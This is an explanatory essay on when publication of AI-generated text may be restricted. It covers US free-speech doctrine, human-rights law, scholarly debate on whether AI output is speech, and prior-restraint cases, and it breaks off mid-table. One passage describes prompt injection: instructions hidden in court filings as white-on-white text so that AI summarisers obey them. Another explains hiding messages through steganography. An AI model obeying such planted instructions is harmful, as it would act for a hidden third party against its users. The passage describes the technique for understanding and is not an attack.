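# When may the publication of AI-generated text be restricted?

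## What a restriction on release is, and who can impose one

AI-generated text is text worded mainly by an AI system. It includes computer code and mathematical proofs as well as ordinary prose. A restriction on release is any measure that stops such text from reaching the public, delays it, cuts parts of it, limits who can read it or attaches a warning to it. Most AI-generated text reaches readers without needing anyone's permission, but the companies that build AI systems (developers, for short) have kept particular texts from the public, and governments have legal powers they could use to do the same.

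People who argue about these measures tend to conflate several questions. Someone who objects to "censoring AI" may mean a statute, a company's decision not to publish a file, or an order that shuts a model down, and an argument that works against one of these often fails against another.

### Generating a text, releasing it, and using the model

Release means making a text available to the public. If a company's model writes a proof on Monday, the company's engineers study it all week, and the company posts it on Friday, then the proof was generated on Monday and released on Friday. Letting outsiders run the model is a separate act from both. Someone can restrict generation, release, or outside access to the model without restricting the other two.

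OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has limited what its staff generate with its AI. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in late 2026 to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, the mathematics that protects online payments and much else. If the staff comply, they generate no text on these problems, so nobody has to decide whether to publish it.

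OpenAI distinguished generation from release when it set up an independent group of mathematicians in September 2026. The group was to help review and disseminate new results, but NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's proviso that the group would not advise on "how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". The models could therefore keep writing proofs while the mathematicians discussed how to publish earlier ones.

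Limits on use of the model have come from government. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Journalists call this a limit on "release" too, but the White House wanted to control access to a tool. Limiting access is blunter than withholding a text, since it prevents every text the excluded users would have generated, including harmless ones, and it does nothing about texts that already exist. But if a developer withholds one dangerous text and leaves the model open to everybody, another user may be able to ask for the same thing and get it.

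### Who can restrict, and by what means

A legislature can pass a statute that bans everyone from publishing a whole class of text and punishes those who publish it anyway. A court, acting on a particular dispute, can issue an injunction, an order that forbids named people to publish specified material.

Executive agencies often restrict release through licences, which forbid anyone to act until an official approves. Printers in England could publish nothing without the prior approval of state or church until 1695, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and ordered it to suspend exports of its Mythos and Fable models. He required a licence for any export and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".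 Anthropic then took the models offline for all users. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) also cites export-control experts who doubted that the department had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. An agency can evidently restrict release for a time even without clear authority to do so.

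Officials can also simply ask. The White House had no licensing scheme for GPT-5.6; it made a request, and OpenAI agreed, though Gold relays a memo in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the arrangement "not our preferred long term model". American lawyers call informal pressure of this sort jawboning. Asking is lawful, and coercion is not: Justice Sotomayor (2024), in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, wrote for the Supreme Court that officials may not try to coerce private parties in order to suppress views that the government disfavours. To tell the two apart, several federal appeals courts look at four factors, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists:

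- the official's choice of words and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The GPT-5.6 request is hard to place on this list. CNN's account contains no threat to OpenAI, but the same administration had moved against a direct competitor earlier that month, and OpenAI's managers almost certainly remembered it.

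A developer needs no legal power to withhold a text, since nobody obliges it to publish. It can also restrict others by contract, for instance through terms of service that let it close the accounts of customers who post certain kinds of output. An outside committee may advise or decide, depending on the role the developer gives it.

In the United States, it matters who imposes a restriction because the First Amendment's free-speech clause limits only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. The clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A private body can count as a state actor when it exercises powers that traditionally belonged to the state alone, but the Court has stressed that very few functions qualify. So a developer that chooses to withhold its own model's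 essay does not violate the First Amendment. If it withholds the essay because an official threatened it, the complaint is against the official.

International human-rights law draws the line a little differently. Its main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have joined it. Under *General comment No. 34* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee's guide to that article, every branch and level of government is responsible. States must also protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, so far as the right can apply between private persons. A company's conduct can therefore be relevant, although the duty falls on the state.

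### How much a measure takes away

Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page report on weaknesses in the software that runs a city's water pumps. Here are five things that might happen to it, from the most severe to the least:

1. Permanent ban. A statute forbids anyone ever to publish the report.
2. Hold. The developer delays the report for sixty days so that the water company can repair the software, and then publishes all of it.
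3. Redaction. The developer publishes thirty-six pages at once and blacks out the four that contain working commands.
4. Access for vetted readers. Engineers who prove their identity may read all forty pages on a secure site, and nobody else may.
5. Label. Anyone may read the whole report, under a notice that an AI system wrote it and no engineer has checked it.

A hold is a delay with a stated purpose and a planned end. For example, OpenAI held a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the five physicists who were to decide on its release said that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" first. Without a purpose or an end, a hold becomes a ban that nobody has had to defend. A hold can also act as a ban if it lasts too long. If a city votes on a new water contract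 in thirty days, a sixty-day hold on a report about the contract keeps it out of the only debate in which it would have mattered.

The order of the middle steps is debatable. Redaction ranks above vetted access here because it removes four pages from everyone, including people who could find mistakes in them, whereas vetted access lets someone competent read the full text. A resident with no credentials would reasonably reverse the two, since they could read thirty-six pages under redaction and none under vetted access.

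### The legal tests

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops a publication before it appears. In *Alexander v. U.S.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reserved the term for orders that forbid a communication before it occurs, as opposed to punishment afterwards. American courts presume such measures invalid, but, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes, the protection is not absolute, and a publisher that avoids a prior restraint may still be prosecuted or sued over what it printed.

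US courts customarily apply a test called strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least speech-restrictive means, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Governments nearly always lose. The Supreme Court counted only one free-speech case in which a law was subject to strict scrutiny and survived, in a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

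Intermediate scrutiny is a milder alternative, under which a law must serve an important interest and must not be substantially broader than that interest requires. Courts have mostly applied it to rules about the time, place or manner of speech. In 2025 the Supreme Court also applied it to a law that targeted unprotected speech and burdened protected speech only incidentally. Which test applies can therefore depend on how a court describes the measure. A statute that forbids publication of the water report directly restricts content. A rule that makes readers prove their identity before they open it might, on a generous reading of the 2025 decision, count as an incidental burden, but only if the court first decided that the report itself was unprotected.

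Under the three-part test in human-rights law, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue one of the aims that Article 19 lists, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that the law must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.

Both strict scrutiny and the three-part test require the government to choose the least intrusive measure that would work, so a restriction's place on the scale of severity affects whether it is lawful. A permanent ban fails if a sixty-day hold would protect the pumps, and the hold fails if blacking out four pages would be enough.

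### Coded messages, steganography, encryption and watermarks

Four terms about hidden content are often confused. A coded message is a second meaning that someone has placed in a text for a reader who knows how to recover it. For example, if two conspirators have agreed that the sentence "Plant the beans on Thursday" in an AI-written gardening column gives the day of a meeting, the coded message is that they will meet on Thursday.

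Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking material so that others don't know the message exists. In the gardening column, other readers see advice about beans and have no reason to look further. Encryption hides only a message's content. If the column ended with three lines of scrambled letters, every reader would know that it held a secret, but only someone with the key could read it. The conspirators could combine the two by encrypting the appointment and then spelling out the scrambled letters in the initials of successive sentences.

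A watermark is a statistical pattern in a text that lets a detector recognise that a particular AI system wrote it. In one simple design, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into preferred and other words, and the system chooses preferred words more often wherever the sense allows. If the rule prefers half of all words and each word is treated as a coin toss, an unmarked text of 1,000 words would contain about 500 preferred ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A detector that knows the rule would easily pick out a text with 600, but a human reader would notice nothing. This kind of watermark resembles steganography in its technique, since both can work through small choices between words, but it only identifies the source and carries no instruction or second meaning.

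People can hide messages for AI systems as well as for human readers. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by Masnick and Moody on the website Techdirt, covers a litigant who hid instructions to AI tools in court filings. The series is named after this technique of planting commands in a text in the hope that an AI system will obey them. White text on a white background is enough to hide the commands from a judge, while a program that summarises the filing still reads them.

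### The grounds for restriction

People who want to restrict an AI-generated text usually argue that its content is dangerous, that no one has checked it, or that it may contain a hidden message. They may also cite an emergency.

The most familiar objection is that the content is dangerous. The danger is often an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The water report, for example, is dangerous only if its account of the pumps is right. The size of the danger depends on uplift, the ability to do harm that a text or model gives someone beyond what they could already find. Anthropic made an argument about uplift in June 2026, after the government had found a way to bypass one of the safeguards on its Fable model. According to Reuters, the company replied that the method exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find.

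The complaint about unchecked content is nearly the opposite, that the text may be false. Text may also be true but too hard for its readers to understand. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow was correct but that they had learned very little from it.

A suspected hidden message differs from both because the visible words may be harmless and accurate. The objection is to what else the text might convey, and to whom.

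A government bound by the treaty cannot restrict publication on the basis of any of these objections as they stand. Article 19 allows restrictions only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals, and the UN Human Rights Committee rules out any other ground. That list does not include the objections that nobody has checked the text or that it may contain a code. An official who wanted to stop an unchecked AI-written guide to drug doses would have to argue from public health, and one who feared a signal to saboteurs would have to argue from national security. Either would then have to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat", which is hard to show when the threat is only a suspicion. A developer that withholds its own text does not have to show such a connection.

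An emergency is a different kind of reason for restriction, because it comes from the circumstances, not the text. The forty pages about the pumps are the same in peacetime and during an attack on the city's water supply, but during the attack a mistake can do more harm and there is less time to avoid one. Governments from wartime censors onward have cited these pressures to strengthen a case they already had. An emergency can make a dangerous text more dangerous or a check more urgent, but it is no reason to suppress an AI-written cookery book. The treaty lets a state go further through derogation, a formal and temporary suspension of some rights during a declared public emergency, but the Committee exempts freedom of opinion, which it says a state can never need to suspend.

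## Is AI-generated text protected speech, and whose?

An AI system has no free-speech rights of its own under present American law, so the First Amendment can protect AI-generated text only through a person's rights. That person might be a reader who wants the text, the developer that built the system, the user who asked for the text, or someone who reads it and decides to publish it. Scholars have argued mostly about the first three. *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) describes a split between those who would protect AI output at least through users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech, and those who would not. But the person who decides to publish matters most when the question is whether the text may be published.

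### Readers' rights

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, think the best argument for protection starts with the reader. It goes roughly like this:

1. The free-speech clause protects people who want to hear or read something as well as people who want to say it.
2. People have a real interest in reading AI-generated text, because they can learn from it, test their opinions against it and use it to decide how to vote.
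3. That interest does not depend on whether the author has any rights.
4. So a government that keeps AI-generated text from willing readers needs as strong a reason as it would need if a person had written the same words.

Few people deny that readers have an interest in receiving AI-generated text. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law against AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion, and point out that it would deprive users of arguments they might have found persuasive. The claim that readers' interest doesn't depend on the author having rights is more contentious. Volokh and colleagues defend it by noting that courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet Americans plainly have a First Amendment interest in reading Aristotle. Two critics, Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, would limit the right to hear to communications that humans generated.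 The Aristotle example shows that readers can have a right to read a text whose author has no rights, but it doesn't refute Manheim and Atik, because Aristotle was human.

The leading authority for readers' rights is the Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and destroyed the mail unless the card was returned within twenty days to request it. In 1963 it held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets. Lamont sued instead of returning the card, and the Post Office treated his lawsuit as a request for the magazine.

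The Court struck down the statute. Justice Douglas wrote that the government may not make people ask in writing for their mail, because the requirement would almost certainly deter some of them. A schoolteacher without tenure, for instance, might be afraid to tell officials that she wanted to read what they had condemned.

The Free Speech Center's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* calls the case the first to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive. Justice Douglas's opinion is narrower. He relied only on the burden of returning the reply card and left open whether the government's standard for identifying propaganda was valid. The general right to receive publications comes from a concurrence by Justice Brennan, which Justice Goldberg joined and whose grounds Justice Harlan adopted. But by 1969 the Court was describing the right to receive information and ideas as well established,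 so the number of justices who supported it in *Lamont* matters little today.

*Lamont* fits AI-generated text well in one important respect, which is that readers can claim rights of their own, as the addressees did. Brennan thought the case might have been troublesome if it had depended instead on the rights of the sender, a foreign government. The statute exempted mail that the addressee subscribed to or was otherwise known to want, so the Court was protecting access to material that nobody had ordered.

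The fit is worse on intention, because the *Peking Review* had human editors who meant to persuade people. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) grants that the listener argument is perhaps the most compelling one for protecting AI output, but objects that a falling tree does not become a speaker because someone hears it. The comparison seems weak, because an AI-written summary of a contract contains claims that a reader can check, believe or repeat, and the sound of a falling tree does not. If the law protects readers so that they can weigh ideas, it covers the summary. Still, the clause protects "the freedom of speech", and a judge could reasonably insist that speech requires a speaker, which is the main point of dispute about the listener argument.

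*Lamont* is also a poor guide to how a court would treat a restriction with a serious purpose. According to Brennan, the government expressly declined to claim the kind of large public interest that would justify a true restriction, and argued that having to return the card was only an inconvenience. A government that blocked an AI-written recipe for nerve gas would claim such an interest.

Vetted access is the measure most like the one in *Lamont*. Suppose an official rule let residents read the report on the city's water pumps only after they gave their names. As with the reply card, they could get the text only by telling the government that they wanted it.

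Human-rights law protects readers more directly. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights expressly includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information and ideas, so readers in states bound by the treaty can rely on its wording.

### The developer's rights and the user's rights

Volokh and colleagues offer two further arguments, which treat the developer or the user as a speaker.

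The argument for developers' rights starts from the rule that companies have speech rights. An AI company chooses its model's training data and uses human ratings to adjust the answers, aiming for output it considers reliable. Volokh and colleagues compare this to a publisher setting up a newspaper to report current events reliably. They also see that this reasoning may protect too much, because a company's hiring and budget decisions influence what it says too, and presumably the First Amendment doesn't protect all of those. The company's staff have also often neither written nor seen the text. The legal scholar Dan Burk likens AI output to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful although nobody meant anything by them. Volokh and colleagues answer that developers, at least, design their models to produce content that humans understand. They call the question of developers' rights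 hard, and think that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

Users can argue that an AI system is a tool for making their own speech. They use these systems to draft text they will edit and publish, fill gaps in a manuscript, or research something they will write about later. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who film police officers in public, because the recording lets them tell others what happened. A law against filming would burden the camera owner's speech even though the camera isn't a speaker. Volokh and colleagues would protect the use of AI programs in the same way.

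The camera argument works best against a law that prohibits using the tool, such as a ban on drafting leaflets with AI. It is weaker as a defense of a particular text that the user has not read and may not want. Someone who types "write me something about water policy" has chosen very little of the resulting text, whereas a person who films a protest has at least chosen where to point the camera.

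### Salib's argument that nobody speaks

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), rejects all of this. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The First Amendment gives its full protection only to communications from someone who holds First Amendment rights.
2. The developer does not communicate the particular output.
3. The user does not communicate it either.
4. The AI system may communicate it, but has no rights.
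5. A company has no speech rights beyond those of the people in it.
6. So no rights-holder communicates the output, and the government can regulate it under more lenient tests than strict scrutiny.

Volokh and colleagues would reject Salib's first step, because they read the Free Speech Clause as protecting speech and not only speakers. Salib concedes that listeners have a First Amendment interest in AI output, but he thinks it is weaker than a speaker's. That makes the last step of his argument more important than it looks.

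Salib argues that a chatbot's output is not its developer's speech, and contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to express a view about totalitarianism, whereas the developers of a general-purpose model want it to be able to say nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably no engineer at OpenAI had any view. In Salib's view, training a model to have good values doesn't make its output the developer's speech, just as raising a child to be kind doesn't make the child's remarks the parent's. A child who says "I love Aunt Jennifer" isn't expressing the mother's feelings about her sister-in-law.

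Salib's argument is persuasive for general-purpose systems but much less so for narrow ones. Volokh and colleagues point to small groups that carefully shape a model to reflect their own views. Salib replies that a model with Buddhist values will still chat about the weather. But a campaign could build a chatbot to argue for its candidate's platform and treat every off-message answer as a defect to fix. That campaign would seem to pass Salib's own test, which is whether the creator chose a message and worked to keep the output on it.

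Salib argues that text an AI system writes at a user's request is generally not the user's speech. He imagines that Amber challenges her friend Betty to write a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and that Betty's haiku mentions cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. The mistake is Betty's, because the poem is her speech. GPT-4 actually wrote the haiku at Salib's request, and he thinks his position is the same as Amber's. He is answering Cass Sunstein, who regards the AI system as the person's instrument, so that a ban on the output regulates the person. Which of them is right probably depends on the prompt. A user who dictates eight points in order and asks for a polite letter has supplied most of what the letter communicates. Salib accepts that a system that repeats a user's words verbatim may act as a scribe, but he doubts that safety laws need to cover such cases.

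Few lawyers think that current AI systems hold rights. Salib observes that Belgians in Belgium have no First Amendment rights either, although they have ideas and can contribute to democratic debate, and that a federal appeals court declined to extend the Bill of Rights to a talking cat. The Supreme Court has justified corporate speech rights as a way for citizens to keep their rights when they associate. If Salib is right that no employee, owner or customer is speaking through an AI's output, the company has no one's speech to defend.

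Salib argues that readers' rights are weak when the speaker has none, and relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford, and the government refused to let him into the country. The Court held that he had no right to speak there, considered only the Americans' wish to hear him, and upheld the refusal. Salib infers that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason is enough to override listeners' rights when the speaker has none. Sunstein thinks the immigration setting explains the result. Salib answers with *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), a non-immigration case in which the Court let California prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

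These two cases seem to support less than Salib needs. In both, the government was controlling access to a person, at a border or in a prison. Americans could still read the Belgian's books, and prisoners could still write letters, whereas a ban on releasing an AI-generated text takes away the text itself. *Lamont*, which the readers won, is closer because the government was holding the magazine itself. Salib distinguishes *Lamont* in a footnote as a case about forcing political dissidents to identify themselves. That reading fits Douglas's reliance on the reply card but leaves out Brennan's concurrence. The level of protection for a text that has readers but no speaker is therefore unsettled, and could be as weak as Salib's bona fide reason standard or as strong as strict scrutiny.

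He also proposes treating AI output as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny. Volokh and colleagues accept the comparison with tools but think it leads to full protection.

### The democratic argument

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, gives three reasons why existing doctrine covers AI-generated content. One is the listener's interest. Another is that humans are involved throughout, building the systems, prompting them, and reading and acting on what they produce. Mei's main reason is democratic self-government. Posts, reviews, images and artwork contribute ideas to public debate, unlike a car alarm or a GPS route. On this view, even a misleading or offensive post is protected, because it still contributes to the debate.

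This argument has the advantage of not requiring a speaker. An AI-written attack on a mayor's budget bears on self-government whether or not anyone meant it. It is less obvious how the argument would cover a proof in particle physics, or computer code, whose status as speech is a separate dispute. Volokh and colleagues also argue that readers are looking for the truth, which is a better reason to protect the proof.

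In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei predicts that courts will protect AI-generated content, but calls for a reconstruction of the doctrine that would lead them to do so. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the circulation of information towards protecting editorial autonomy, a publisher's control over what it says and carries. Mei warns that companies can now use free-speech law to defeat rules meant to protect elections and children.

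### What judges have said

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social-media companies remove posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. Justice Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about algorithms. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their decision even when an algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about platform owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it determine what counts as hateful, because perhaps no human being has then made an expressive choice.

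Barrett was discussing the removal of posts, and she left the question open. But her doubt applies at least as strongly to the writing of text. A developer that tells a model to be helpful is less directly involved in writing any given paragraph than a platform owner is in setting a rule against hateful posts. Her concurrence binds no court, but it shows that at least one justice takes concerns like Salib's seriously.

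A trial court faced the question directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself, and she blamed his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. She sued the chatbot's developer, its founders and Google. The developer asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred her claims as it had barred similar claims about older media.

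In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she wrote that the developer had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot). The developer had likened chatbots to other media without showing how they were alike. Courthouse News overstated her position when it reported that she had said the models are not speech. She said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights that qualifier.

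Conway also ruled that the developer could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", according to an Associated Press report on the website of the Free Speech Center. Although she was not yet willing to call the chatbots' output speech, this ruling suggests that she found the listener argument more persuasive than the developer's claim to be a speaker.

The two sides disagreed about intention much as the scholars did. Garcia argued that a machine without sentience cannot intend to express anything. The developer replied that its characters produce "pure speech", so the court need not look for an intended message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia with a parallel from copyright, which protects only works with a human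 author. The parallel helps against a developer that claims to be speaking, but less against readers, because copyright exists to reward authors and a reader's interest in a text doesn't depend on whether anyone deserves a reward.

The free-speech group FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had assumed the output was not expressive and had overlooked several groups whose rights were at stake. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a defendant that loses such a motion has no automatic right to appeal immediately, so the developer asked for permission. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so the case produced no final judgment on whether the output was protected speech.

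*Garcia* is weak evidence for either side. A trial judge's preliminary order doesn't bind other courts. The suit was also about compensation for harm from private conversations, and nobody was trying to publish the chatbot's words or stop their publication.

### One text in three situations

Suppose a city is about to vote on a new water contract, and an AI system writes an 800-word critique of it. The same critique could reach readers in different ways.

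In one version, a resident asks for the critique and reads it on her phone. Volokh and colleagues would say that she has a reader's full rights, and perhaps a speaker's too if she is preparing a letter to the council. Salib would say that her relation to the system is the same as Amber's to Betty. But he requires the government's justification to be legitimate and not a pretext, so even he would not let the city ban AI-generated criticism of its contracts merely because it disliked criticism. The resident would have some protection on either view, and the dispute would matter most if the city had a plausible reason for the ban, such as that AI critiques often get the prices wrong.

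In another version, a consulting firm tells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to keep the firm's records of city contracts up to date. The agent posts the critique on a public forum, where nobody asked for it, and nobody at the firm has read it. The user's argument fails here because the firm didn't request the critique. The developer's argument is also at its weakest, because its staff could not have foreseen the post. Barrett's doubt applies fully. That leaves the readers' argument. *Lamont* supports it because that case concerned unordered mail, but a court that requires a speaker would not find one.

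The case would be different if the firm had instructed the agent to post a thousand versions of one slogan. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo treat posts from such bots as their creators' speech. Salib accepts that people can speak through a bot if they fix its message narrowly enough in advance.

In the last version, the editor of the local newspaper reads the critique, checks the figures against the contract and prints it. She is a human speaker with First Amendment rights, who knows what the text says and has chosen to publish it. Because she means something by publishing it, it doesn't matter whether the AI system meant anything. Salib agrees. If Amber recites Betty's haiku in the street, the recital is Amber's speech, and an AI-written slogan that a user reviews and posts is the user's speech. He adds that a law against dangerous outputs need not stop OpenAI from posting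 one it has already received. He thinks a narrow ban on publishing the most dangerous outputs might survive, but treats that as a separate question because the ban would restrict the publisher.

The law has long protected people who publish words they did not write. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper could invoke the First Amendment for a paid advertisement by supporters of the civil-rights movement. Similarly, a politician who reads out a speechwriter's draft is still speaking. If AI authorship removed this protection and two newspapers printed identical editorials, an official could inspect the editors' drafts and suppress only the editorial that an AI wrote. If Mei is right that the Supreme Court has come to favour editorial autonomy, current doctrine gives its strongest protection to a publisher's choice of what to print.

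Even if Salib's argument is correct, it applies much less to releasing AI-generated text than to generating it. When a developer's staff read a model's essay and post it on the company's website, a government that orders them to take it down is restricting human speech.

The editor need not agree with the critique to adopt it, since newspapers print letters they disagree with. But a firm that uploads ten thousand pages that no employee has opened can hardly claim to have said everything in them, even though it chose to publish them. Salib expected the platform cases to depend partly on how far a company endorses what passes through its filters, and the same question would arise here. In cases between the careful editor and the firm that read nothing, courts would have to look at what people actually did to decide whether they had adopted the text.

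An editor who adopts AI-generated text takes on liability for it as well as gaining protection. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, notes that the established exceptions to free speech, such as defamation, still apply to AI-generated content. If the critique falsely accuses the water company's director of bribery, the editor can't escape a lawsuit by saying that an AI system wrote it.

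### The European Union's exemption for reviewed text

The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line, but uses it to decide who must label text, not who may publish it. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses an AI system to generate or manipulate text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial, unless the use is purely personal. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

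The Act exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided that a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Text that a freelancer had read would still need a label if nobody took responsibility for publishing it, as would text that a publisher took responsibility for but nobody had read. If the water-contract story took place in the EU, the newspaper could print the critique without a label, but the consulting firm would need one for its agent's post. The duty would not apply to the resident who reads the critique on her phone, because she has published nothing.

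The exemption gives publishers a reason to have someone read what they publish, because they can omit the warning if a person reviews the text and a firm takes responsibility for it. Readers who care about origin for its own sake may then never learn that an AI system wrote an editorial. The exemption does not settle whether unreviewed text counts as expression. An American law on this model would raise a separate First Amendment question, because it would compel publishers to say something. Volokh and colleagues suggest that some disclosure requirements for AI speech may be constitutional.

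## When a government may stop publication in advance

Someone who reads an AI-written text and decides to publish it has much the same free-speech rights as any other publisher. A government that objects can try to stop her before the text appears or punish her afterwards. American law makes it much harder to stop her than to punish her. Human-rights law also tends to make stopping her harder than punishing her, but it gives governments more discretion.

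### Why stopping a text ranks as worse than punishing it

The view that stopping publication in advance is worse than punishing it afterward is older than the United States. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that people may put what they like before the public but must answer for publishing anything "improper, mischievous or illegal". Chief Justice Hughes quoted him in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and described preventing advance restraints on publication as the chief purpose of press freedom.

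An editor who risks ten years in prison has more to fear than one who must leave out four pages. The case for treating prior restraint as worse than punishment after publication therefore depends mostly on who decides, and how.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Justice Brennan wrote that a censor, whose job is to censor, may well be less responsive than an independent court to the interest in free expression. He noted that Maryland's highest court had reversed the state's film board in all three reported cases. This is weak evidence at best, because three cases are few and distributors presumably appealed when they expected to win.

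Officials also have an easier task if they act in advance. A prosecutor has to convince a jury that someone committed a crime, but officials seeking an injunction need only convince a judge, who can then punish disobedience as contempt of court.

Finally, a mistaken restraint is hard to detect. When a judge suppresses a text, it stays sealed and outsiders can't compare the official warnings with what happens after publication, so they can't tell whether the text was ever dangerous.

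Still, a penalty can do more damage than an injunction. Hughes acknowledged an old criticism of Blackstone, that a free press would be "a mockery and a delusion" if the authorities could punish harmless publications afterwards. A vague criminal law can silence thousands of writers who are never prosecuted, whereas a writer under an injunction against four pages knows exactly what to leave out.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the ranking. If someone uses a published report to poison a city's water, jailing the author does not help the victims. The threat of jail could have protected them only if the author knew what the report contained and feared the penalty. Suppose officials estimate, correctly, that posting a report carries a 10% chance of an attack that would kill 200 people. The expected loss is 20 lives, and a sixty-day hold would avoid it. Most people would accept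 the hold, but a court that required near-certainty of harm would refuse it because there is a 90% chance that no attack would follow.

The usual defence of the demanding standard is that judges never see a correct estimate of the risk, because the estimate comes from officials who will be blamed for an attack but not for suppressing a harmless report. If those officials say 10% whenever a report worries them, but the true risk is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.02 lives, and the same reasoning would justify hundreds of pointless holds.

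This defence seems stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. A court that wrongly delays a report can let it appear later, but nobody can recall commands that ten thousand people have copied. American justices have disagreed sharply about whether that difference justifies even a few days' delay.

### Near v. Minnesota

A 1925 Minnesota law let courts close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Two years later a county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that had accused the police chief of graft and illicit relations with gangsters, and the county attorney himself of failing to act. After nine issues a judge ordered the paper to stop publishing, and later made the ban permanent. Jay Near, the publisher, could start another paper only if a court approved of its character, and he risked up to a year in jail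 if it didn't.

The Supreme Court struck down this use of the law by five votes to four (Oregon State University, *Press Freedoms*). Minnesota had pointed out that publishers could defend themselves by proving that their charges were true and printed with good motives. Hughes rejected this argument because a legislature that could demand such proof from Near could demand it from any newspaper, even for articles not yet printed. From there, he wrote, "it would be but a step to a complete system of censorship".

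That reasoning matters for AI-generated text because people often complain that nobody has checked it. After *Near*, an American legislature almost certainly could not require people to prove an AI-written article accurate before posting it.

Hughes added that protection from prior restraint is not absolute. In wartime a government might prevent "actual obstruction to its recruiting service", or stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops. He also listed obscenity and incitement to violence or the forcible overthrow of the government as exceptions. The case involved none of these, so his list was commentary rather than part of the ruling.

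Later judges have relied most on the troopship example. A sailing date is a single fact that an enemy can use at once to attack the ship and drown the soldiers aboard. Voters learn almost nothing from the date, and the reason for secrecy ends when the ship arrives. Few texts share these features. An AI-written essay arguing that a war is a mistake might discourage recruits, but only by persuading them, and it contributes to the debate that press freedom exists to protect.

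### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* published material from a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The government asked the courts to stop further publication. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused by six votes to three.

In a joint opinion only a few sentences long, the justices held that the government bore a heavy burden of justification and had not met it. Their views on what would have been enough appear only in their nine separate opinions.

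| Justices | What would have justified an order |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing, although Douglas left open what a declared war might change |
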